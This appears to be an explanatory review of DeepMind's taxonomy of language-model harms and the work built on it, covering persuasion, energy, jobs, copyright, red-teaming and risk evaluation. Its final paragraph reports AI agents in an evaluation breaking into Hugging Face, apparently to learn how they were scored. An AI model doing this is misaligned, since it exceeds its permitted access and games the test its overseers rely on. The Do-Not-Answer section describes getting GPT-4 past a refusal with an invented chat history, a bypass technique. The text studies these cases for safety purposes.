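*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. In a separate test, the AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised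 the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage did not come from seeming human. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, participants found it more humanlike, but it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were roughly as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants seldom noticed the difference. This mechanism differs from the one Weidinger and colleagues predicted, and changing the persona's warmth would do little to affect it.

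The effect also faded. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hidden persuasion proved much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A finer opinion scale detected a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

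One reason was that few conversations offered an opening. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. To estimate the effect on those whom the arguments did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people reached, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

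This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity cannot fully explain the difference. A passing remark is probably a weaker argument than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

So open persuasion by chatbots is as powerful as Weidinger and colleagues feared, at least in the short term, but this test barely supports their fear of influence that users do not notice. However, the test changed only the chatbot's instructions, which were deliberately restrained. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, although outside auditors would then have more chances to detect the bias.

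#### Blame and gender

If users think of a chatbot as an agent with intentions, they may blame it for its mistakes and overlook the company that made it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case about wrong advice on bereavement fares, the airline denied liability for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Companies may therefore try to shift blame to chatbots, as predicted, but a single case does not show that users blame the chatbot instead of the company.

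Weidinger and colleagues cited a study of five South Korean voice assistants that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. They worried that such products present serving others as a woman's role. In 2022 they suggested remedies including voices without a gender and a choice of many voices. A company can make an assistant seem human without giving it a female identity. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, for example, made a chatbot more humanlike and called it Alex in English, a name used by both men and women. It is not settled whether today's chatbots reinforce the stereotype as the older voice assistants did.

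### Automation, access and environment

#### Energy

Developers train a model once but run it every time someone uses it. A single answer takes far less energy than training, but the answers from a popular service can add up to as much. Weidinger and colleagues cited estimates from 2021 in which Amazon's cloud division attributed 90% of machine-learning demand to running models, and the chipmaker Nvidia attributed 80–90% of the workload to it. If energy use follows the same proportions, running models takes four to nine times as much energy as training them. The estimates covered all kinds of machine learning, so applying them to language models was a guess. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in the 2021 report that "most" companies used more energy running neural networks than training them, but changed "most" to "some" in the 2022 version.

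Later measurements make a rough check possible. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. Training Gopher had caused emissions of 380 tonnes. The number of prompts with the same emissions is

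380,000,000 g / 0.03 g ≈ 12.7 billion

A service that answered a billion such prompts a day would reach that total in less than two weeks. The comparison is only approximate, because newer models take more energy to train than Gopher did and long tasks use far more than the median prompt. It still supports the prediction that running a widely used model can have a larger environmental impact than training it.

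Greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use. Under Jevons' paradox, using a resource more efficiently can increase demand so much that total consumption rises. Weidinger and colleagues applied this to training, where savings might lead laboratories to build larger models. The same reasoning applies to use. Google reported that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which would lower total consumption only if the number of prompts grew less than 33-fold. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so its figures do not show whether total consumption rose or fell.

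#### Jobs and access

Weidinger and colleagues did not expect mass unemployment in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that automation would create a few well-paid "frontier" jobs, such as developing the technology, and many poorly paid "last-mile" jobs, such as checking a model's output for errors. Such a change might not show up in employment figures. If 100 jobs paying $40,000 were replaced by ten paying $150,000 and ninety paying $28,000, employment would stay the same and average pay would rise slightly, to $40,200, but nine in ten of the new jobs would pay less than the old ones.

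Weidinger and colleagues cited US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that the number of customer service workers would fall by 2029 as automation spread, but that demand for translators would rise rapidly. Translation software was still limited, and demographic change was increasing the need for translation. These projections date from 2021, so they cannot show whether the predicted split between frontier and last-mile jobs has since appeared.

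Language models could also make jobs worse without eliminating them. Robots took over some dangerous and dull tasks in factories and warehouses, but some workers then faced a faster pace, tighter control and less contact with colleagues. Weidinger and colleagues thought customer service workers might face the same if they had to spend their time checking a model's answers.

Weidinger and colleagues also expected the benefits of language models to go mainly to people with good internet access, suitable devices and the skills to use them. Basic access has since spread widely, with more than a billion people now using chatbots, according to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. But developers may still build better products for groups whose languages the models handle well, and those groups would then benefit more.

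#### Creative work

Copyright protects the words of a novel but not its ideas or style. A model can therefore write a story that imitates an author's work closely enough to compete with it without infringing copyright. Weidinger and colleagues compared this to "patent-busting", in which a company designs a product that does the same job as a patented one without infringing the patent. They noted that such imitation could also benefit the public by making creative and educational material more widely available.

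A US court took up the argument in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Part of the test for "fair use", the main exception to US copyright, is whether the copying harms the market for the original. Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned that a model could flood the market with competing books and so reduce authors' sales, even if none of those books infringed anyone's copyright. This "market dilution" is essentially the harm Weidinger and colleagues described. Chhabria thought it could make copying books for training unlawful, which would partly close the loophole they had identified.

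Meta still won because the authors presented no meaningful evidence that dilution was happening. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. The prediction has some support as a legal theory, but *Kadrey* did not establish that authors had lost sales.

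## Who has used the taxonomy, and what do its critics say?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviews documents that classify the risks of AI, and has since been extended to cover 74. In November 2025, Google Scholar listed 1,106 citations of DeepMind's 2021 report, more than for any other document in the review that the team could look up there, and 668 of the 2022 paper. Citation counts don't measure how many people used the taxonomy, since a paper may cite it only as background. However, researchers on at least three projects built on its categories, and each group changed them to suit its purpose.

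### Rules, test questions and a database

DeepMind itself was an early user of the taxonomy. In September 2022 the company presented Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Their starting model seldom produced harmful language unless users provoked it, so they had few mistakes to base rules on. Instead, they looked for likely failures in the literature, drawing broadly on the taxonomy's areas of discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. Eighteen of the 23 rules belong to four groups that the researchers link to particular sections of the 2021 report.

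To train Sparrow, raters received one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. A second model learned to predict these judgements, and training rewarded Sparrow for answers that people were likely to prefer and that seemed to follow the rules. After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

The four rules that the models broke most often all came from the taxonomy's discussion of anthropomorphism. Among the cases rated for each rule in the conversations collected for training, the models claimed feelings or opinions in 41%, a human identity in 33% and a body in 30%, and built a relationship with the user in 28%. They made threats in 9%. These conversations came from many versions of the model, so the percentages do not describe the finished chatbot. Still, a developer who looked only for toxic language would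 have missed some of the most common failures.

Glaese and colleagues also found limits to the taxonomy when they wrote rules for Sparrow. They considered "toxicity" too ambiguous for a rule and took narrower definitions from other research. They added a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories, which the 2021 report does not mention. They left out environmental harm and other problems that a rule about conversation can't fix. Training on the rules could also worsen biases that appear only across many answers, even as individual answers improved. Ten of the Sparrow paper's authors, including Glaese and Weidinger, had worked on the taxonomy, so the project shows that the categories were usable but is not an independent endorsement.

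Researchers outside DeepMind have used the taxonomy to write test questions. For *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled 939 questions that a responsible model should refuse, challenge or answer only in general terms. They kept five of the taxonomy's six areas and divided them into twelve types of harm. GPT-4 drafted the questions, but it tended to refuse when given only a description of a harm and a request for examples, so the researchers gave it an invented chat history in which it had already listed the types of harm and asked it to continue. They then tested six models. Llama 2 followed the fewest risky instructions, and ChatGLM2 followed the most.

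Wang and colleagues left out the area on jobs, access and the environment, saying they considered only models that work with text and cannot operate other software. This does not fully explain the omission, because such models still use electricity and can still replace workers. A more convincing reason is that refusing requests would not prevent these harms. Refusal also cannot prevent some harms in the areas they kept. For example, none of their twelve types covers poor performance in some languages, such as Javanese, which a model cannot improve by refusing questions.

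The AI Risk Repository is a much larger adaptation. Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to place new material in an existing classification and revise the classification until the relevant material fits. They started with the taxonomy in DeepMind's 2022 paper because it was highly cited and among the most comprehensive, and had already gone through several versions.

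After three rounds of revision they had seven domains with 24 subdomains. Six of the domains correspond to DeepMind's six areas. A comparison of the headings suggests that thirteen subdomains have a counterpart in the 2022 paper and eleven do not. Five of the new ones sit within the original areas:

- attacks on AI systems themselves
- pollution of the information that a society shares
- loss of human agency
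- competition between developers
- failures of governance

The other six make up a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". It covers systems that pursue goals that conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, the welfare of AI systems, and risks from several systems interacting.

Over three-quarters of the documents discuss something in the seventh domain, for which DeepMind's taxonomy had no heading. But the domain covers ordinary unreliability as well as conflict with human goals, so the figure does not show that most authors were concerned about advanced AI. The 2022 paper was also broader than most, covering about thirteen of the 24 subdomains by the count above, compared with eight for the average document.

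The Repository also includes official documents, such as a 2024 profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks in that profile into categories that partly derive from DeepMind's, but this isn't evidence that the institute adopted the taxonomy.

### Listing risks and measuring them

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. DeepMind's taxonomy has much the same limitation. It separates observed risks from anticipated ones but does not estimate how often a harm occurs or how much damage it does. A developer who can work on only one problem cannot tell from the taxonomy whether to choose leaked phone numbers or stereotypes.

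*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a hazard as a possible source of harm, and a risk as the likelihood and impact of that harm. A swimming pool, for example, is a hazard, and the risk depends on who is near it and whether they can swim. By these definitions, most of the taxonomy's 21 entries are hazards or harms rather than risks. Weidinger and colleagues did not claim to have measured them, and in 2021 they called for better tools to do so.

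Two years later, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and eleven others at Google DeepMind proposed testing for such harms at three layers, which they called capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Their reasoning came from safety engineering, where testing each part of a complex system separately cannot establish that the system is safe, because accidents also arise from how the parts and the people interact. Their main example was misinformation.

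At the capability layer, testers examine the model and its outputs. They might check its statements against an encyclopedia or ask questions that invite common misconceptions. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone, so testers can also rate how realistic the output looks and whether it concerns a subject, such as an election, on which a falsehood would be especially damaging.

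Tests of human interaction measure how a system affects the people who use it or see its output. Researchers might test whether participants can recognise synthetic images, or measure their beliefs before and after they read a model's text. Such tests can also reveal problems with a remedy. Earlier research on misinformation found that labelling some content as false can make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. If labels on AI-generated images have the same effect, a company that labels every image its model produces could make people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes from other sources.

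Systemic impact is the effect on a whole society, economy or environment. For misinformation, researchers might track trust in the news media or estimate how much false synthetic material is circulating. They can measure these effects directly only once a system is in wide use, although forecasts and pilot studies can give some warning. Weidinger and colleagues said that model developers should be mainly responsible for capability tests, companies that build products with the model for tests of human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for systemic tests.

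They then surveyed the tests they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Three-quarters of the tests assessed text. Four assessed audio and none assessed video, though there were tests for harmful video that nobody had yet applied to generative AI. Most were at the capability layer. Coverage was narrow even for familiar harms. Of 83 tests for stereotypes and other problems of representation, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with bias linking occupations to binary gender. The survey could have missed tests the group had not heard of, but it suggests researchers had concentrated on harms that were easy to measure.

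For the survey, Weidinger and colleagues also revised the six areas, drawing on other groups' taxonomies. The table compares the revised areas with the 2022 version and the AI Risk Repository.

| 2022 paper | 2023 framework | AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Representation & Toxicity Harms | Discrimination & toxicity |
| Information Hazards | Information & Safety Harms | Privacy & security |
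| Misinformation Harms | Misinformation Harms | Misinformation |
| Malicious Uses | Malicious Use | Malicious actors & misuse |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Human-computer interaction |
| Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms | Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms | Socioeconomic & environmental harms |
| None | None | AI system safety, failures & limitations |

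The fifth area changed the most, from "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", named for where the harms arise (in conversation), to "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", named for what people lose. The new area keeps manipulation and overreliance, and adds the use of a person's likeness without consent and the use of people's work or data without consent or fair payment. The old heading would not have fitted these additions, because a deepfake can injure someone who has never used the system. But the change weakens the original principle of grouping harms by how they come about. The 2023 version also covers several things the 2021 report excluded, including images and sound, the working conditions of data labelers, and the environmental impact of developing models.

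The 2023 framework only partly addresses the complaint about measurement. Test designers can choose the wrong things to measure. One stereotype test that Weidinger and colleagues discuss treated the association between "Norwegian" and "salmon" as harmful. Developers who use the same test repeatedly may also learn to improve the score without making the system safer, so Weidinger and colleagues wanted outside evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers.

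The taxonomy does not rank the harms. Testers can count leaked addresses and estimate lost jobs, but the two results have no common unit, and someone still has to decide how much of each is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues argued that such decisions need a legitimate process, such as one involving expert groups or democratic institutions.

Some of the researchers who found that tests at the human interaction layer were rare have since run one. The trial of personalised chatbots by Akbulut, Weidinger, Gabriel and others belongs to that layer because its findings about attachment could not have come from examining the chatbot's answers alone.

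### Context and participation

Derczynski and colleagues criticise the taxonomy directly. They consider taxonomies like it invaluable for surveying the whole field but "too broad" for assessing a particular product. A model that makes up facts may pose a high risk when someone asks it about politics but a low risk when someone asks it for a short story. A developer who checked every product for all 21 risks would waste effort on some and might examine others too superficially.

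"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" proposes a set of "RiskCards", each a short document about one risk. A card describes the risk, gives evidence or a realistic example of harm, and states who could suffer it and in what circumstances. It also includes prompts that led real models to produce harmful text. Assessors choose the cards that apply to a product and use the prompts as a starting point for their own tests. They can reuse a card for other products because it is not tied to one model.

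Derczynski and colleagues' cards supplement the taxonomy. The group gave each of the 21 risks a code, from W1.1 for stereotypes to W6.4 for unequal access, so that people writing cards can show where each one belongs in the taxonomy. They also coded a second taxonomy, which covers harms from algorithms. DeepMind's group had deliberately left out risks that depend on a specific application, so the two groups agree that a general list is not a product assessment. If they disagree, it is over how useful the list is without that assessment.

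The 2023 framework considers context in its second and third layers. This works best when testers know what the product is and who will use it. Testers of a general-purpose model often do not know this, so Weidinger and colleagues suggested first testing imagined uses, starting with the most dangerous, and then monitoring how people actually use the model.

A related objection is about who decides which risks belong on the list. Anyone can add or edit a RiskCard, because Derczynski and colleagues did not want academic or industry laboratories to dictate which risks matter most. Their concern applies to Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy, which grew out of workshops with DeepMind's own researchers, though they did not single out DeepMind. The literature review brought in a wide range of outside work, but the same researchers chose what to take from it. People who had lost work to automation, for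 example, might have described that risk differently or given it more space.

Weidinger and colleagues shared some of this concern and called for wider participation in 2021, but their later projects did not obviously achieve it. Three of the 2021 report's 23 authors also held university positions, whereas the 2023 framework's thirteen authors all listed only Google DeepMind. The raters who judged Sparrow all lived in Britain, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, and 81% were white. They often disagreed about subtler offences such as microaggressions (indirect expressions of bias against a marginalised group). Such raters may also miss local stereotypes, including those about caste.

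Wider participation has drawbacks too. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it takes people's time, and that testing how a system treats a minority may require collecting sensitive information about its members. Open editing avoids some of these problems but favours people who have the time and confidence to contribute. Derczynski and colleagues drew the starter set of RiskCards from published research, so the people most affected by a harm did not necessarily have a larger part in describing it.

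### Ethics and safety

Research on the dangers of AI has long been divided between two communities. People in AI ethics have mostly studied harms that are already visible, such as discrimination, and many of them argue that speculating about future catastrophes draws attention away from the victims of existing systems. People in AI safety have focused more on systems that might become powerful enough to escape human control. Many of them reply that such a disaster could be irreversible, so it would be too late to act once the evidence was clear.

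The 2021 report left out superintelligence and other distant capabilities, which made the subject manageable and kept the discussion close to the evidence. The omission could also reinforce the division between research on near-term and long-term risks, because a developer might work through all 21 risks in the taxonomy without asking whether a model would pursue a goal that nobody had given it.

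The report's exclusions are better understood as a limit on scope than as a rejection of safety research. Its authors knew the safety literature well. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier proposed having AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers. For longer-term risks, the report refers readers to a 2021 paper whose lead author, Zac Kenton, also worked on the report. The report also aimed to broaden and organise the discussion of safety and ethics together.

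By 2023, Weidinger and colleagues thought that generative AI was forcing the two communities together, because harms that had seemed far apart in time now came from the same systems. They also thought familiar problems such as bias were becoming more complex as those systems improved. They argued that their three layers could serve both communities, since testers can check whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon in much the same way as they check whether it spreads falsehoods. Their definition of "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms" mentions systems that circumvent human control, but the specific risks they list under it concern manipulation, dependence and the misuse of people's identity or work, not systems with goals of their own.

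Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another author of the taxonomy, later challenged the division on different grounds, arguing that social harms can accumulate into an existential risk. A society might survive disinformation, surveillance or unemployment alone, but together they could leave it too weak to withstand a crisis. If this is right, much of the taxonomy already concerns existential risk, although it would need to describe how the harms reinforce one another. The argument does not cover a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which the taxonomy still leaves out.

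An incident in July 2026 exposed this gap. The evaluator METR reported in August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. The taxonomy's malicious-use area comes closest to covering the incident, but it assumes a person who intends to cause harm. The incident fits better in the AI Risk Repository, under conflict with human goals and under risks from several AI systems interacting. Both categories are in the domain that Slattery and colleagues had to add.
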